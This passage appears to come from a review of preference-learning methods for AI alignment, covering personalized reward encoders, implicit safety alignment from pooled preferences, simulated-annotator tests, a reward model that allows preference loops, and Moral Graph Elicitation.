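
In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues replaced fixed groups with a short list of numbers for each person. One neural network, the encoder, estimates the list from several of the person's comparisons. Another computes a utility from the list, a request and an answer. The researchers trained the two networks together to reproduce people's choices, with a penalty that keeps the lists from spreading out more than the data justify. After training, the encoder can estimate a new user's list from only a few comparisons.

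The method needs several choices from each person, labeled as that person's, on pairs that people disagree about. If every pair has one good answer and one bad one, everyone makes the same choices. The choices also don't put people's utilities on a common scale, so the utilities can guide an answer to one user but can't be used to weigh one user's preferences against another's.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use a similar encoder, but to find what people with different goals have in common. They assume each person's reward combines a personal part with a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one, and even a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences learns this.

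The trouble is that the pooled model also learns the goals of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown prove that with T outcomes, a pooled fit adopts one context's entire ranking once that context's share of the data exceeds

(T − 1) / (T + N),

where N is the smallest number of outcomes lying between any two that people in different contexts rank differently. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, T is 3 and N is 0, so the threshold is two thirds. That is exactly where X overtakes Y. With a thousand outcomes and N still 0, it rises to 99.9%, so for long lists the theorem guarantees little.

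A majority can dominate well below such a threshold. In one simulated task, all users wanted a robot to stay out of certain areas, but most wanted it to stand still and a few wanted it to run. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority. The reward model trained on the pooled data correctly scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also scored standing still too highly, which would make it unsuitable for any new task that involves moving. The researchers' method learns a set of skills from the different users' comparisons, then trains a controller to choose among those skills for the new task. They report far fewer safety violations than when they trained on the new task's reward alone, and performance close to that of methods given the true safety penalty. However, the simulated users shared a safety rule by design, and real annotators may disagree about what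 is unsafe.

### A test with a known answer

With real annotators, nobody knows the true groups or their utilities, so researchers can't check whether a model has found them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) uses simulated annotators instead. Its model is for judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid first. It has eight utility functions, each a weighted sum of seven ethical criteria, and a "gate" that uses facts about a participant to assign each function a share. A small neural network adds a correction, which a penalty keeps small.

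Nowak defined a population with hidden moral types, regional differences and deliberate biases, and simulated 5.6 million sessions of the questionnaire, which produced about 98 million usable choices. The model had no access to the hidden structure. It recovered the exact order of importance of the seven criteria, but it recovered the hidden groups less well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.671 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). All sixteen checks that Nowak specified in advance passed, although he says two are weaker than their titles suggest.

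This usefully tests the software and whether the questions could in principle reveal such groups. It can't show that people fall into such groups, because Nowak created the groups. No model has yet been trained on real answers. The questionnaire collected 206 responses from 12 people before launch, but Nowak set those responses aside as internal testing.

The amount of data will also be a problem. Nowak cites a rule of thumb that a neural model of choice needs at least 50 observations per weight. The correction network alone has 2,353 weights, so it would need about 118,000 choices, but he expects several thousand for each stratum of the real sample. He has therefore registered a simpler statistical model, a hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit, as the comparison. Outsiders can't yet check the recovery in detail because he is withholding the names of the criteria and the planted values until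 August 2030 to avoid influencing participants.

### Adding a part that allows loops

Groups can explain many loops in pooled choices. Another approach models the loops directly without assuming a cause. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a larger neural network can't model them, because it still gives each answer a single score.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each answer a utility r and also a vector v of length 1. The log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j are

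(r_i − r_j) + v_iᵀ W v_j,

where W is a matrix that makes the second term change sign when i and j trade places. In two dimensions, the second term is the sine of the angle from v_i to v_j, multiplied by a strength that can depend on the request. Three vectors 120 degrees apart make a perfect loop, like rock, paper, scissors.

The formula can reproduce the patient percentages (70, 80 and 60) that no utility function could. Their cyclic part, calculated with HodgeRank, is 0.61 per pair, and vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees with a strength of 0.70 produce it.

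Huang and colleagues first created artificial preferences in which three answers form a loop and a fourth beats them all. Their model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than an earlier model that had vectors but no separate utility. They then trained reward models on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of several answers.

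| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors only (best version) | Utility and vectors (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains are small and probably do not come from modelling loops. The benchmark tests whether answers are correct, safe or on topic, so it contains few questions where a loop would be the right result. On Llama, the new model scored 60.1% at mathematics, against 64.5% for Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues stress its lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.5% against 73.5%, but those percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the lead a single question. Removing one of the model's constraints raised the score of a larger version from 70.7% to 71.3%, almost as much as the gain over Bradley–Terry.

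The vectors may also carry some of the ordinary ranking information that the utility is meant to capture. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). A developer therefore can't use the size of the second term to measure how cyclic people's preferences are, although HodgeRank does allow such a measurement.

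Huang and colleagues train an AI system with this model by starting with the utility part alone and gradually adding the cyclic part over several rounds. With Gemma as the preference model, the system won 46.8% of comparisons on a set of hard requests, while a system trained with Bradley–Terry scores won 40.9%. GPT models judged the comparisons, so these win rates reflect the GPT models' preferences. The researchers also report separate checks that the judges agree with people.

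### Asking which value is wiser

All the methods so far take the annotators' choices as given and aim to explain them better. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead proposes Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that asks people a different question and doesn't have them compare answers.

A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a particular request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks what the participant paid attention to when making similar choices, leaves out whatever mattered only as a means to something else, and writes up the rest as a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then see two cards and a context, and say which value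 is wiser there. One value is wiser than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what was important about the other or balances the other against something else. These judgments are combined into a graph of values, where each arrow runs from one value to another for a stated context.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested this method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labeled these people as experts.

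These figures measure whether people accept the procedure, which matters if an AI developer wants to use it publicly. They are not evidence that the winning values are wise, or that another sample would pick the same ones. Many participants said they left with a clearer idea of what was important to them. That may be a benefit, but it also means the interview changed the answers it was collecting, as Slovic's account that people form preferences while being questioned would predict. A different interviewer might have led them to different conclusions about what was important to them.

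Stating the context removes one source of disagreement, since two people can hold that different values are wiser for a frightened teenager and for a married couple without contradicting each other. It doesn't settle what to do when they disagree about the teenager. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and majority votes on the values themselves, because these discard what people have learned from experience. But participants can also split over which of two cards is wiser, or rank three cards in a loop, and a developer then needs a rule for combining their judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues left the question of how to train an AI system on the graph for later work.
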